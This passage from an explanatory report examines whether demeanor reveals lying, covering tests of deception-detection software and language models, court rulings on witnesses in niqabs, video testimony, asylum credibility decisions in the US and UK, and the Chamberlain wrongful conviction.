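Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of this work in October 2026. Across 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets, average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to a setting where half the statements are lies. This is 20 points higher than people's usual accuracy. It is also close to the roughly 70% reported for trained assessors working by hand, so the reviewers suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

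Newer technology has hardly raised accuracy. After adjustment for other differences, simple statistical models scored about 80% and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, about 79%. Models that researchers had specially trained for the task scored 83%. The reviewers' searches ended in March 2025, so these figures leave out later systems.

Markowitz and Levine tested four language models in August 2026, including one released that year. Each model judged 700 statements using a summary of one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, it could also look up passages from the main writings on that theory. The passages did not improve accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without.

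Even that overstates the models' skill. Of the 700 statements, 416 were true, so answering "true" every time would have scored 59%. Averaging the models' accuracy on truths with their accuracy on lies gives about 53%. These four models could barely tell lies from truths in the material as a whole, though stronger models available by then might do better.

The choice of theory mainly changed how often the models judged statements to be true. They judged 88% true when using Levine's truth-default theory, but only 32% when using the theory that liars avoid checkable details. In one set of interviews, 112 students denied cheating at a trivia game, and 94 of them were honest. Using truth-default theory, the models classified 74% of these students correctly, compared with about 30% using some other theories, but judging every student honest would have been correct for 84%.

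### Why a high score on one dataset often fails on another

The software's scores depend heavily on where the statements came from. Loconte and colleagues found that about a quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, while the fake ones came from people paid to write them on an online job platform. Because the two groups of writers differed in more than honesty, software could score well by learning how paid writers sound, which would not help it judge a witness.

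Language models not trained on the hotel reviews also judge them more accurately than other material. In Markowitz and Levine's tests, models given a summary of the theory that honest accounts contain more details and complications judged 71% of the reviews correctly. With the same summary, the same models correctly judged only 52% of people's descriptions of friends they liked or disliked, and 56% of transcripts from real trials.

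Another problem is how researchers decide which statements to label as lies. Only 12% of the reports in the October review used statements that someone could check against a known event. Many of the rest relied on people following an instruction to lie, and about a quarter inferred who was lying, sometimes from a verdict or from other people's impressions. Software trained on verdicts, as with the courtroom clips described earlier, learns to predict whom courts disbelieve.

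Even when statements are reliably labeled true or false, the signs of lying change with the subject. A liar reviewing a hotel has to invent a stay, while a liar describing a friend only has to reverse an opinion. Loconte and colleagues cite software that was trained to spot false opinions but did no better than chance on false statements about people's plans. Some verbal signs of lying in one language also don't indicate lying in another. On average, testing a model on a different dataset lowered accuracy by only about five points, but researchers had run this test on fewer than a quarter of the models. A court can't infer from these results how the software would do on a cross-examined witness whose lawyer helped to draft the statement.

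If the software did reach 74% accuracy in court, for both truths and lies, and 10% of witnesses lied, about three quarters of the witnesses it flagged as liars would be honest. A judge could treat the result as one piece of evidence among others, but people are not good at combining software's judgments with their own. Brennen and Magnussen describe an experiment in which software correctly classified 69% of statements about people's plans. When people could adjust or overrule its decisions, accuracy fell to chance.

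## Face veils, screens and video links: whether the face must be seen

If words carry most of the useful information about lying, a court should lose little when it can't see a witness's face. Judges have had to decide whether this is true when Muslim women have asked to testify in a niqab, a veil that covers the face except for the eyes. In the leading English and Canadian cases, the woman had to show her face to testify.

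### Why judges have wanted to see the face

The idea is at least 400 years old. At her 1615 trial as an accessory to the murder of Sir Thomas Overbury, Ann Turner protested that if she could cover her face in church, she should be able to do so in court. Sir Edward Coke reportedly answered that God could see through a covering but people could not, and that "the countenance is often an index to the mind". Leggatt, who quotes the exchange, found no source for it earlier than an 1821 book of anecdotes.

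In *Re S*, an English family case from 2006, a young woman asked the court to annul a marriage that she said she had been forced into. She agreed to take off her niqab if the only man present, her own lawyer, could not see her, so he hid behind an umbrella propped on the bench in front of him. The judge, who was also a woman, considered it essential to observe a witness's demeanor "to assess accuracy and credibility". She recommended using a female judge and a screen in later cases. But this would rarely work in a criminal trial, where the defendant is usually a man with a right to be there.

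That problem arose in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. N.S.* (2012). A woman known as N.S. said her cousin and uncle had sexually assaulted her when she was a child. At the preliminary inquiry, a hearing to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial, she asked to testify in her niqab. The judge noted that she had removed it for her driver's license photograph, which a woman had taken, and would remove it for a border check. He decided that her belief was "not that strong" and ordered her to uncover her face.

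Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for four of the seven Supreme Court judges, gave two reasons for thinking that the face matters to a fair trial. The first was the familiar argument that judges and jurors need to see it to assess credibility, and the second was that cross-examining lawyers use it to decide what to ask next. She quoted a New Zealand judge who had faced a similar request in 2005. He described witnesses whose manner changes abruptly under questioning, including those who look as if they are thinking "I hoped not to be asked that question".

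This second reason is stronger because the lawyer doesn't need to know what the look means. An honest witness may dread a question too, but the lawyer can use the look to decide where to press, and the answers can then expose a lie.

McLachlin had little evidence that either reason was correct. No expert had testified, and the record contained only a four-page unpublished review suggesting that untrained people can't detect lies from faces. She held that the importance of seeing the face was too deeply rooted in criminal justice to set aside without "compelling evidence". In effect, N.S. had to disprove the traditional assumption, though McLachlin accepted that later research could strengthen or weaken the arguments.

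### The Canadian test and its critics

The majority rejected any fixed rule and told judges to ask four questions:

1. Would removing the niqab interfere with the witness's religious freedom? She needs to show only that her belief is sincere. Its strength matters later, if at all.
2. Would wearing it create a serious risk to the fairness of the trial? It would not if nobody disputes her evidence.
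3. Can the court find an arrangement that respects both rights?
4. If it can't, would the benefits of uncovering her face outweigh the harm? The harm includes discouraging other women who wear niqabs from reporting crimes.

McLachlin added that the risk of a wrongful conviction weighs heavily in favor of removing the veil when the defendant's liberty is at stake, the witness is central to the case and her credibility is vital. These conditions hold for nearly every sexual assault complainant. Justice Abella, who dissented, pointed out that such a complainant's evidence is always contested, so the exception for undisputed evidence would not help her and she would have to choose between wearing her veil and pursuing her complaint.

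Abella accepted that seeing more of a face is better than seeing less, but she did not think the difference was large enough to justify making a woman choose between wearing a niqab and testifying. A court can still see the eyes and gestures of a witness in a niqab, and hear her voice and her answers. Canadian courts already heard witnesses who spoke through interpreters, testified by telephone or had faces partly paralyzed by a stroke. In one case the Supreme Court had admitted what a three-year-old told her mother, although the child never testified. Abella would have required a witness to uncover her face only when the face itself was relevant, for example when her identity was in dispute.

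Justices LeBel and Rothstein preferred a complete ban on the niqab. They thought the majority's test would be hard to apply, because evidence that seems uncontroversial at first may become important later. This objection is fair, but it supports always allowing the niqab as much as never allowing it. They chose the ban because they saw a trial as an act of communication, which a niqab restricts.

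A year later, in *R v D(R)*, Judge Murphy of Blackfriars Crown Court in London followed the Canadian majority, although here the woman in the niqab was the defendant. He ruled that she could not testify unless the jury could see her face, which he called "crucial" for evaluating her evidence.

The case for uncovering the face seems weaker here. In Canada the majority was protecting a defendant who might go to prison because a jury believed a veiled accuser. Murphy was protecting the public interest in an effective trial, and the order could harm the defendant herself. If she kept her veil on, the jury would not hear her side from her at all, and would lose far more information than if she testified with half her face covered.

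### What happened to N.S.

The Supreme Court sent N.S.'s case back to the original judge, Weisman, who applied the four questions and again ordered her to remove the niqab. According to *Toronto woman who lost fight to wear niqab in court 'disillusioned'*, a newspaper report reposted by the Middle East Forum, he thought that lawyers could not tailor their questions without assessing her demeanor, and that this could lead to wrongful convictions.

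N.S. testified with her face uncovered in January 2014. The Toronto Star's *Sex-assault case that led to Supreme Court niqab ruling ends abruptly* reports that, as a compromise, the public sat in another room and watched a camera feed that showed only the back of her head.

Another judge sent the case to trial, but prosecutors withdrew the charges later that year. They said they had reviewed the evidence and some additional material and saw no reasonable prospect of conviction. A defense lawyer said the evidence at the hearing supported the view that N.S. had made up the allegations. Her own lawyer said she was disillusioned that no court would consider them on their merits. Nothing in the prosecutors' explanation suggests that seeing her face made a difference, so we can't tell from the case whether uncovering it helped anyone find the truth.

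### What sight adds to sound

The best general estimate comes from Bond and DePaulo's review, in which observers were right 53.0% of the time with sound alone, 54.0% with sound and picture, and about 50.5% with silent video. Observers also did worse with silent video than with a written transcript. Their accuracy did not differ reliably between transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound.

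Even if the extra percentage point from seeing the speaker were real, it would make very little difference in a trial. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a witness is lying, and is equally accurate with liars and honest people. An impression of lying should raise that chance to 32.6% if it comes from the voice alone, and to 33.5% if the judge can also see the witness. A niqab would remove only part of that difference, because the eyes and body remain visible.

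An experiment described in the University of Portsmouth's *Listen closely* comes closer to testing McLachlin's point about cross-examination than these averages do. Participants either saw and heard a mock suspect or only heard one, and had to remember the answers, think of follow-up questions and decide whether the suspect was lying. Those who only listened asked more and better questions, and judged 61.7% of cases correctly, compared with 35% for those who also saw the suspect.

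The researchers' explanation is that people who only listen can pay more attention to the answers. That seems plausible, and it is some evidence against the claim that a questioner needs to see the face. But 35% is far worse than guessing, which we would not expect from distraction alone. More likely, those particular suspects had a misleading manner, so the gap would probably be smaller with others. An experienced trial lawyer may also find it easier to watch and think at the same time.

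*Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* reports three experiments in which people who judged statements only by how detailed they were did better than people without guidance. Being able to see the speaker did not make their judgments worse. If a court concentrates on what a witness says, seeing the witness's face may therefore do little to help or harm its judgment.

### Experiments with veiled speakers

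Leach, Ammar and colleagues (2016), in *Less is more?*, tested the judges' assumption. They randomly assigned women to wear a niqab, a hijab (which covers the hair but not the face) or no veil, and to lie or tell the truth. According to Pacific Standard, 60 women acted as witnesses in the first study. The observers were 232 people in Canada in that study and 291 people in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands in the second.

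In both studies, observers were more accurate when the women wore a niqab or a hijab than when they wore neither. They did no better than chance when the women were unveiled, according to the American Psychological Association (2016).

Observers also did better when the women wore hijabs, which leave the face in full view. This counts against the idea that hiding the face helps by forcing people to listen. The women in the unveiled group may instead have happened to be harder to read. If the researchers divided the 60 women evenly, each group had only about 20, perhaps too few to even out the large differences between speakers.

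*Detecting lies in veiled witnesses*, another experiment with 60 women, found that veiling had no significant effect on the accuracy of 90 observers. When the women's faces were covered, observers relied more on what the women said. The evidence that veils improve lie detection is shaky, but studies have more consistently found that they do not noticeably harm it.

Vincent Denault and colleagues criticized Leach's study in a 2017 comment that Leggatt cites. They objected to its methods, its analysis and its imitation of a court, and thought it would be naive to change court practice because of it. In *Detecting deceit during trials*, Denault and Jupe similarly argued that researchers who had called the Supreme Court of Canada's position on nonverbal behavior unfounded had overlooked how trials differ from experiments.

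The study does have these limits. Nobody cross-examined the women for two days, and because the researchers assigned the veils at random, many of the women were probably not used to wearing one. But these limits are not evidence that seeing a face helps in a real trial, and that evidence is still missing. The main reason to doubt that it helps is Bond and DePaulo's comparison of sound with video, which drew on many more speakers and does not depend on Leach's study.

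A veil may affect whether people believe a witness even if it doesn't affect how accurately they detect lies. In *Unveiling the Truth*, 120 people each watched one of four videos of a sexual assault complainant testifying. The videos varied whether her face was covered and whether she wore a Muslim garment. People found her more credible in a niqab or a hijab than when she wore neither. The garment itself seems to have made the difference, perhaps because it suggested that she was devout. A defendant could reasonably worry about this effect, but having the witness take off her niqab would not remove the effect if she kept a hijab on.

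### Blind observers

Courts do not ban blind people from being judges or jurors. Leggatt uses this to show how odd the reasoning about niqabs is, because if judges need to see faces to assess witnesses, it seems to follow that blind people should not serve in either role.

*Lie Detection and Blindness* (Sak-Wernicka, 2021) compared how accurately blind and sighted people in Poland detected lies. According to Leggatt, the blind participants were slightly more accurate on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the evidence from sound recordings and makes it hard to argue that nobody can judge honesty fairly without seeing a face. However, it does not show that the two groups were equally accurate, and people who have listened closely all their lives may get more from a voice than a sighted judge who suddenly can't see the witness.

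### Screens and video links

A screen in court usually stops the witness from seeing the defendant but, unlike a niqab, leaves the witness's face visible to the judge, jury and lawyers. A video link also shows the court the witness's face, although on a monitor and from another room.

Under the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, witnesses under 18 in criminal trials in England and Wales can use these arrangements, known as special measures. So can complainants in sexual cases and adults whose evidence would suffer because of a disability, fear or distress. A screen must leave the witness visible to the judge, jury and lawyers. Some witnesses can also record their evidence, including cross-examination, before the trial. The judge must give the jury any warning needed to ensure that the arrangement does not prejudice the defendant.

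In 2012, the Supreme Court of Canada noted that it had upheld similar rules for children because the defendant could still see the witness. American law puts more weight on making the witness face the defendant. In *Pitts v. Mississippi* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that a judge must find that a particular child needs a screen before allowing it, even if state law entitles every child to a screen.

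Video links do not seem to make testimony harder to judge. Goodman and colleagues (1998), in *Face-to-Face Confrontation*, had children play with a man they did not know and then testify about it in a real courtroom. Mock jurors saw some children in person and others by closed-circuit television. The jurors could tell accurate from inaccurate testimony just as well over the link, and younger children were less suggestible when they used it. But jurors had a worse impression of children who testified by video. Orcutt and colleagues (2001), in *Detecting Deception in Children's Testimony*, included children who lied, and found no sign that jurors judged the truth more accurately when they saw the children in person.

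A prosecutor may therefore face an awkward choice, because a video link may help a young child give better evidence but also make the jury less inclined to believe it. The effect on the jury could disappear as people become used to video, since jurors in 1998 had much less experience of talking to people on screens.

### When the whole hearing is remote

Remote hearings can change outcomes, though not necessarily because of demeanor. In 1999 Cook County, Illinois, began holding most of its felony bail hearings by closed-circuit television. Diamond and colleagues (2010) found in *Efficiency and Cost* that the average bail in those cases rose by about half, but did not rise in the kinds of case that still had live hearings. Judges may have felt less sympathy for a person on a monitor, but poor picture quality or trouble talking privately with a lawyer could also have hurt defendants.

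*Remote Adjudication in Immigration* (Eagly, 2015) found that detained immigrants in the United States were more likely to be deported when their hearings took place by video. Judges did not reject their claims more often, but people on video were less likely to have a lawyer or apply to stay. The difference in deportations arose because fewer people made a claim, though researchers who looked only at final outcomes might have blamed judges' impressions of faces on a screen.

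Both studies give good reason to worry about whether remote hearings are fair. But the researchers had no way to check which decisions were correct, so the studies don't show that judges become worse at detecting lies.

### Reasons that do not depend on catching lies

A court sometimes needs to see a face to identify someone. This is a strong reason for a brief check, which a female official can make in private. N.S. had already accepted something similar for her driver's license. Identification is a reason to show the face in open court only if the jury has to compare it with something, such as a photograph of a suspect.

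LeBel's argument from openness doesn't depend on whether faces reveal honesty. The public should be able to see justice being done, and a witness's expression can help show what she means. But a lawyer who is unsure what a veiled witness meant can ask her. In N.S.'s case, the public also saw less of her than it would have if she had testified in her niqab in open court.

In *Coy v. Iowa*, the US Supreme Court said that testifying face to face with the defendant puts pressure on a witness to be honest. A niqab leaves that pressure in place, because the woman wearing it can see the defendant. A screen removes it, but courts allow screens for frightened witnesses partly because facing the defendant can also make it harder to tell the truth. In a passage that Abella quoted, a Canadian appeal judge warned that it is "difficult to dogmatize" about which effect will be stronger.

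A niqab does prevent the defendant from seeing the accuser's face. Someone imprisoned on the testimony of a person whose face they have never seen may find the trial unfair, even if seeing it would not have helped the jury. That is probably the best remaining reason for asking a prosecution witness to uncover her face, though the defendants in N.S.'s case were her relatives and may well have known what she looked like. This reason does not support the order in *R v D(R)*, where the defendant was the one wearing the niqab.

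## Demeanor in asylum decisions

Asylum applicants have to show a well-founded fear of persecution at home. They typically explain it through an interpreter to a single official, who can usually see their face clearly. There may be little other evidence, because people who flee in a hurry seldom bring proof and the witnesses are usually still in the country they fled. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, tells officials in its handbook that few applicants can document everything they say.

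Asylum decisions often depend on whether the official believes the applicant, and the outcome can vary greatly with who is deciding. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) reported that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted 88% of Colombian asylum claims, while another granted 5%. The two judges may have disagreed about the law or about conditions in Colombia, so the gap doesn't show that they read demeanor differently. But if both had been good at telling true claims from false ones, their results should have been much closer.

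### What American judges may count

In the United States, immigration judges decide the asylum claims of people the government is trying to deport. They work for the Justice Department and sit without a jury. Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, they may base a credibility finding on an applicant's "demeanor, candor, or responsiveness", on how plausible and consistent the account is, or on any other relevant factor. An inconsistency can count against an applicant even if it is unrelated to the heart of the claim. The judge is supposed to consider all the circumstances together.

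An applicant who loses can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is also part of the Justice Department, and then to a federal appeals court. The court must accept the agency's findings of fact unless any reasonable decision-maker "would be compelled to conclude to the contrary", a standard lawyers call substantial evidence review. This makes an immigration judge's findings even harder to overturn than a trial judge's, which are reviewed under the "clearly erroneous" test. An appeals court that is firmly convinced an immigration judge made a mistake must still leave the finding alone if a reasonable person could have made it.

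The US Supreme Court's *Garland v. Ming Dai* (2021) is the leading modern case on this kind of review. Ming Dai, a Chinese visitor, said officials had forced his wife to have an abortion, and that police had broken his ribs and jailed him when he tried to stop them. He asked for asylum so that he could bring his wife and daughter to safety, but did not mention that both had already traveled to the United States and gone home. The immigration judge noted that Dai "paused at length" when confronted with this omission. When asked for the real story, Dai said his wife had gone back to her job and her elderly father, and he had stayed partly because he had no job in China.

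The immigration judge denied Dai's claim without formally finding that he was not credible, and an appeals court held that it therefore had to treat his testimony as true. The Supreme Court rejected that rule. It said that appeals courts don't make credibility decisions, and that the immigration judge, "who actually observes the witness", is best placed to make them.

Dai's pause added very little to the case against him, because an honest man might also hesitate before explaining why his family had gone back to a country he called dangerous. The trip and his explanation for it were much stronger evidence, and both were in the transcript.

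### The bobbing leg

In the Ninth Circuit's *Singh v. Bondi* (2025), the applicant's manner was the main evidence against him. Daya Singh, an Indian citizen, sought asylum with his wife and child. His evidence concerned at least two alleged attacks and his links to an Indian political party. He answered his own side's questions readily, directly and without emotion. When the immigration judge asked follow-up questions, he fidgeted, bobbed his leg and seemed increasingly frustrated. He became nervous and reluctant to answer when challenged about discrepancies in his testimony. The judge associated this more with dishonesty than with genuine anxiety, and did not believe him.

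Singh lost again before the Board, and in August 2025 three appeals judges denied his petition. They held that the immigration judge's "contemporaneous and detailed observations" of his demeanor were substantial evidence. An adverse credibility finding, they said, may rest on any one of the grounds in the REAL ID Act. Their decision mentions discrepancies but does not describe them or rely on them to uphold the finding. (It is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but it applies earlier decisions that do.)

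The judges were reviewing the finding deferentially, and current law may have left them little choice. But the observations are weak evidence of lying, because honest people fidget and seem nervous almost as often as liars do. The detail of the observations doesn't help much, because a precise description of a bobbing leg is good evidence that the leg was bobbing but doesn't explain why.

An honest applicant would also have had reason to become tense when Singh did. The change in his behavior sounds more informative because the judge could compare it with how he had acted earlier, but he probably expected the earlier questions. The later ones came from the judge, who would decide whether he could stay, and some were about apparent flaws in his story.

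Singh may still have been lying. The immigration judge gave little weight to his documents, and some of the reasons were sensible. His supporting letter came from a political leader he had never met, and at least one medical record dated from ten months after the second alleged attack. The discrepancies may also have been serious, in which case they would have been a better reason than his leg for refusing him asylum.

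### Evasive answers and a wrong calendar

Other American applicants have lost because of both their demeanor and what they said. The Second Circuit's *Ullah v. Bondi* (2025) concerned a man from Bangladesh who said political opponents had kidnapped and beaten him. The immigration judge found him evasive and unresponsive at times. He had also given inconsistent evidence about when he was rescued, when he was beaten and hospitalized, and why he changed hospitals. Relatives and acquaintances sent letters to correct their earlier statements, but the letters created new inconsistencies. The appeals court denied his petition.

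The court treated Ullah's evasiveness as demeanor and noted that such findings receive "particular deference". But the record showed that he avoided questions about the political rallies and meetings he had attended, and a reader of a transcript can usually see whether someone answered a question. Evasiveness of this sort is better evidence than fidgeting, and an appeals court has less reason to defer to a finding that it can check for itself. Ullah would probably have lost even if nobody had watched him testify.

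The Ninth Circuit's *Zhanhui Xu v. Pamela Bondi* (2026) is harder to assess. Xu, a Chinese man who said he had converted to Christianity, lost because of his demeanor, his responsiveness, and changes, inconsistencies and omissions in his testimony. The court said its own review of the record confirmed all these factors. It could have checked the changes and omissions in the record, but it could have known how Xu looked only from someone's written description, and its short decision doesn't include one.

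Judging the content of testimony can also go badly wrong, especially when the testimony comes through an interpreter. Salaruddin Eqbal said he had been a bodyguard to senior Afghan politicians and that the Taliban had tortured him in the 1990s and hunted him after retaking power in 2021. An immigration judge disbelieved him, largely because the notes of an early interview said he started work in 1972, two years before he was born.

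In *Eqbal v. Blanche*, Engelhardt (2026) explained for the Fifth Circuit that Eqbal had said 1372, which corresponds to 1993 in the Afghan calendar, but the interpreter had written 1972. Eqbal pointed this out throughout the proceedings, including at a hearing where he had no lawyer. The judge also found it implausible that a middle school student could guard an important official. But "middle school" was apparently the only label the asylum form offered for education below university, and Eqbal was about 19 at the time.

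Another of the judge's questions shows how an honest person can be made to look evasive. The judge asked Eqbal whether he remembered denying, in the early interview, that he had ever been detained. Eqbal tried to explain the supposed denial by saying that the interview had been limited to yes-or-no questions. But he had nothing to explain, because the interview notes recorded his account of being imprisoned and tortured for a month. Anyone watching him search for an excuse might reasonably have thought he looked as if he was lying.

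After deciding that Eqbal was not credible, the judge gave little or no attention to photographs of him with Afghan leaders, what seemed to be his government employment cards, and Taliban documents calling for his arrest. Warby had criticized the same practice of judging credibility before weighing the documents in *Dutta*, the case of the cosmetic surgeon. In August 2026 the appeals court threw out the decision and sent the case back. The court did not find that Eqbal was telling the truth, and the agency may still consider the fact that he did not claim until the hearing that the Taliban had injured his hand at the airport.

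Eqbal won because the mistakes were in the written record, where three judges who had never met him could find them. A misreading of his manner would not have shown up there. Under the approach in Singh's case, a detailed note that Eqbal fidgeted and grew frustrated when asked about 1972 might have been enough to support the finding against him.

### A British judge asks what "evasive" meant

British judges have become more willing to question findings based on demeanor, as *SS (Sri Lanka)* suggested they should. The Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-003978* (2026) concerned a Kurdish man from Iraq who had made a colleague pregnant and said her family wanted to kill him. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears asylum appeals first, heard his case in April 2025 and rejected his appeal in July, partly because the judge found that he had given his evidence in an evasive manner.

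The Upper Tribunal judge, Blum, found this reasoning inadequate because the first judge had given no example. Blum wrote that drawing conclusions from demeanor "can often be dangerous or unreliable", especially without a clear description of it. The first judge could have listed any particular questions the man had dodged. If the man had only looked shifty, the first judge should have described what he did, so that a reader could consider other explanations.

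The first decision had other faults. The first judge thought the man had contradicted himself by saying that the police would not help and also that a judge had ordered an arrest. The man's full answer was that a judge ordered the arrest but "he was not arrested". The first judge held it against him that he had not told officials in August 2023 that the woman's family had killed her, and ignored his explanation that he heard this from his mother only in 2024. The first judge also referred to "numerous other discrepancies" without identifying them.

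In April 2026 Blum sent the case to a different judge for a completely new hearing. The ruling is a modest precedent because it is unreported and the Home Office's representative agreed that the decision contained errors. An American court might also have objected to the word "evasive" without an explanation, since American judges have to give specific reasons for disbelief. But in *Singh* a detailed description was enough, whereas Blum's remark suggests that a description makes a conclusion about demeanor easier to examine but not necessarily safe.

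### What official guidance recommends

Guidance for asylum officials in Europe mostly tells them to judge the applicant's account rather than demeanor. UNHCR's *Beyond Proof* (2013), a study of credibility assessment in the European Union, advises against relying on demeanor because trauma and culture affect how people present themselves. The EU Agency for Asylum's 2024 guide on evidence and risk assessment tells officials to assess whether an account is detailed, consistent and plausible. The British Home Office uses similar tests and asks its caseworkers to consider whether trauma, shame or fear of officials might explain gaps in an account.

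Since 2004, British law has required officials and judges to treat certain conduct as damaging to an applicant's credibility, such as failing to claim asylum in a safe country on the way. The Kurdish man's failure to claim in France was one of the findings against him that Blum did not challenge. The rule has problems, since people may travel on because they have family in Britain or because a smuggler tells them to. But it concerns what applicants did, which they can dispute with evidence, rather than how they looked in the hearing room.

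The EU's Court of Justice may soon say more about how officials should assess credibility. Two Dutch cases, *Ramadi* (C-7/25) and *Kirkuk* (C-8/25), raise the subject, and UNHCR (2025) issued a statement on it for them. An Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, gave an opinion on March 19, 2026. The Centre for Migration Law's *Overview of CJEU judgments and pending cases* (2026) listed both cases as still pending in June. The headings for new judgments in EUAA's *Quarterly Overview of Asylum Case Law* (2026), published in September, do not indicate a ruling since then.

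The CJEU has ruled on the related question of how far national courts may decide for themselves whether an asylum account is credible. *S v Minister van Asiel en Migratie (Quotal)*, decided on June 4, 2026, concerned an applicant's right to a "full and ex nunc examination", in which the court considers both facts and law as they stand on the day it decides. EUAA summarizes a recent ruling as holding that national procedural rules do not limit the full scope of this review. An American appeals court has no such power over the facts, though the comparison is not exact because the European court is usually the first court to hear the case. A court that hears the applicant afresh can still misread the applicant's manner, just as an official can.

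### How trauma changes what an official sees

Many applicants have experienced violence, but estimates of how many have lasting psychological effects vary widely. In a 2005 review in *The Lancet*, Fazel, Wheeler and Danesh estimated that about 9% of refugees resettled in Western countries had post-traumatic stress disorder. Zachary Steel and colleagues estimated a rate of about 31% in a 2009 review that also covered people still living amid conflict.

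The disorder can make people behave in almost opposite ways. Some become emotionally numb and may describe torture in a flat voice. Others are constantly on edge, which can make them restless, irritable and quick to startle. Some dissociate, or lose touch with their surroundings, and may stare past the interviewer or lose track of a question. The same person may react in all of these ways in one afternoon.

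The judge described Singh as unemotional when telling his story and restless and frustrated when challenged. Nothing in the appeals court's decision shows that he had the disorder, but this behavior would fit a traumatized applicant as well as it would fit a liar or a man afraid of losing.

Officials can't solve this by looking for signs of trauma. If they expect real victims to weep or tremble, as some of the Edinburgh mock jurors did, they will disbelieve those who have gone numb and favor anyone who can fake distress. An asylum official who has heard hundreds of terrible stories may also have firmer ideas about how a victim should look, despite never having learned which stories were true.

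Trauma also affects the content of testimony. In a study published in the *BMJ* in 2002, Jane Herlihy, Peter Scragg and Stuart Turner twice interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia about the same events. Britain had already accepted them as part of groups, so they had little reason to invent anything. Discrepancies between their two accounts were common, more so in peripheral details than in central ones. Among people with severe post-traumatic stress, discrepancies increased with the time between interviews. Asylum cases often last for years, so a traumatized applicant may well contradict an earlier interview without lying.

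This weakens the usual advice to rely on content, but content is still a better guide than manner, because officials can investigate a discrepancy in ways they can't investigate a bobbing leg. They can ask whether the discrepancy concerns something central, how long ago the first interview was, and whether the interpreter or the applicant made the mistake.

### Culture and interpreters

Officials may also find it harder to tell when people from other cultures are lying. In a 1990 experiment, Charles Bond and colleagues filmed Americans and Jordanians lying and telling the truth. Observers could detect some lies told by people from their own country but none told by people from the other. In later studies by Bond and Adnan Atoum, people could sometimes detect lies across cultures. But even within a single culture, people do only slightly better than chance, so cultural differences can't reduce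 their accuracy much.

Asylum specialists do not necessarily know the signs of lying better than other people. Pär Anders Granhag, Leif Strömwall and Maria Hartwig surveyed employees of the Swedish Migration Board in 2005 and found that many of their beliefs about these signs did not match the research. The survey did not test how accurately the employees could detect lies.

An interpreter makes the official's task harder still. The official watches the applicant speak in a language the official doesn't understand, and hears the translation only afterward. The official then has to remember the applicant's expressions and guess which phrase each one went with. A long pause may mean that the applicant is inventing an answer or that the interpreter is searching for a word. The interpreter may also leave out the applicant's hesitation or emphasis.

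These changes can affect whether people believe a witness. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson played mock jurors two versions of the same interpreted testimony, one with the witness's polite forms of address and one without. The jurors rated the witness as more trustworthy in the polite version. Applicants who do without an interpreter may seem less credible because they are speaking a second language, as the Swedish eyewitnesses did.

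### "Something has to be decided"

There is a serious argument for considering an applicant's demeanor. Some applicants lie, documents are often missing or forged, and officials must still decide the case. According to this argument, demeanor is at least some evidence, and it is rarely the only reason for a refusal.

Even when the evidence points neither way, officials don't need demeanor to decide a case. They can fall back on the burden of proof, which is usually on the applicant. This may be harsh on an honest applicant with no documents. Officials can also use demeanor without treating it as proof. If an applicant becomes agitated when asked about a date, the official can ask about it in another way, offer a break, or check the interpreter's notes, and then judge the answers.

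The claim that demeanor is rarely the sole ground fits most of these cases. In *Ullah*, *Xu* and the British appeal it was one reason among several, and in *Dai* the pauses hardly mattered. *Singh* is the exception and shows that American law allows a finding to stand on demeanor alone. A handful of appeals can't show how often this happens. They also reveal only cases of mistaken disbelief, because an applicant who is wrongly believed on the basis of demeanor has no reason to appeal.

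Demeanor can do harm even when it is only one reason among several. Even when an official must decide whether a story is more likely true than not, an impression no more accurate than those in the experiments should change the decision only if the case is nearly even. Where the standard is lower, demeanor should matter even less often. For claims made before June 28, 2022, British judges generally ask only whether an account is reasonably likely to be true. If a judge took that to mean a one-in-four chance, an impression of lying should change the decision only when the chance of a lie was already above about 71%.

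Officials also risk counting the same evidence twice. Singh and Dai both reacted badly when confronted with problems in their accounts. Once a judge has counted such a problem against an applicant, the applicant's discomfort at being asked about it is almost no further evidence of lying, since honest people dislike such questions too. Yet in a written decision, the inconsistency and the nervousness can look like two separate reasons for disbelief.

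Blum used a stricter test in the British appeal, asking whether the first judge would inevitably have reached the same decision without the errors. Several findings against the man still stood, but Blum could not say that the result would have been the same, so the man got a new hearing. In *Singh*, the appeals court gave no reason for disbelieving Singh other than his fidgeting, frustration and nervousness.

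## Wrongful convictions in which grief or calm was read as guilt

Police may start judging a suspect from how the person reacted to a death or to the first questions about it. Lawyers call this demeanor evidence, and it has contributed to the conviction of innocent people who seemed too calm or too upset.

### The Chamberlains and the dingo

Nine-week-old Azaria Chamberlain disappeared from her family's tent at Ayers Rock, in central Australia, on the evening of August 17, 1980. Her mother, Lindy, said she had seen a dingo at the tent. One coroner found that a dingo had killed the baby, but a second sent the parents to trial. The prosecution argued that Lindy had cut Azaria's throat in the family car, and in October 1982 a jury convicted her of murder and her husband, Michael, of being an accessory.

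The prosecutor spent most of his closing speech on blood, soil and damaged clothing, but he told the jury that the parents had not behaved like people who had lost a baby to a dingo. He argued that Michael's short search showed he knew what had happened. The prosecution also relied on Michael's failure to show great grief, his early acceptance that Azaria was dead and his willingness to talk to reporters.

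The Royal Commission of Inquiry into Chamberlain Convictions (1987), led by the judge Trevor Morling, found innocent explanations for most of the couple's behavior that had been read as guilt. Up to 300 people were soon searching the dunes, and Michael had stayed behind to comfort his wife, Lindy. He said his religious faith had comforted him. Lindy had been visibly distressed, and six campers who didn't know the family thought her grief was genuine.

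Some of Michael's behavior was odd. He asked a police officer whether he could photograph the jaws of a dingo the police had shot. Morling called this strange, but "equally extraordinary whether Azaria was murdered or taken by a dingo". Odd behavior suggests guilt only if guilty people are more likely than innocent people to behave that way.

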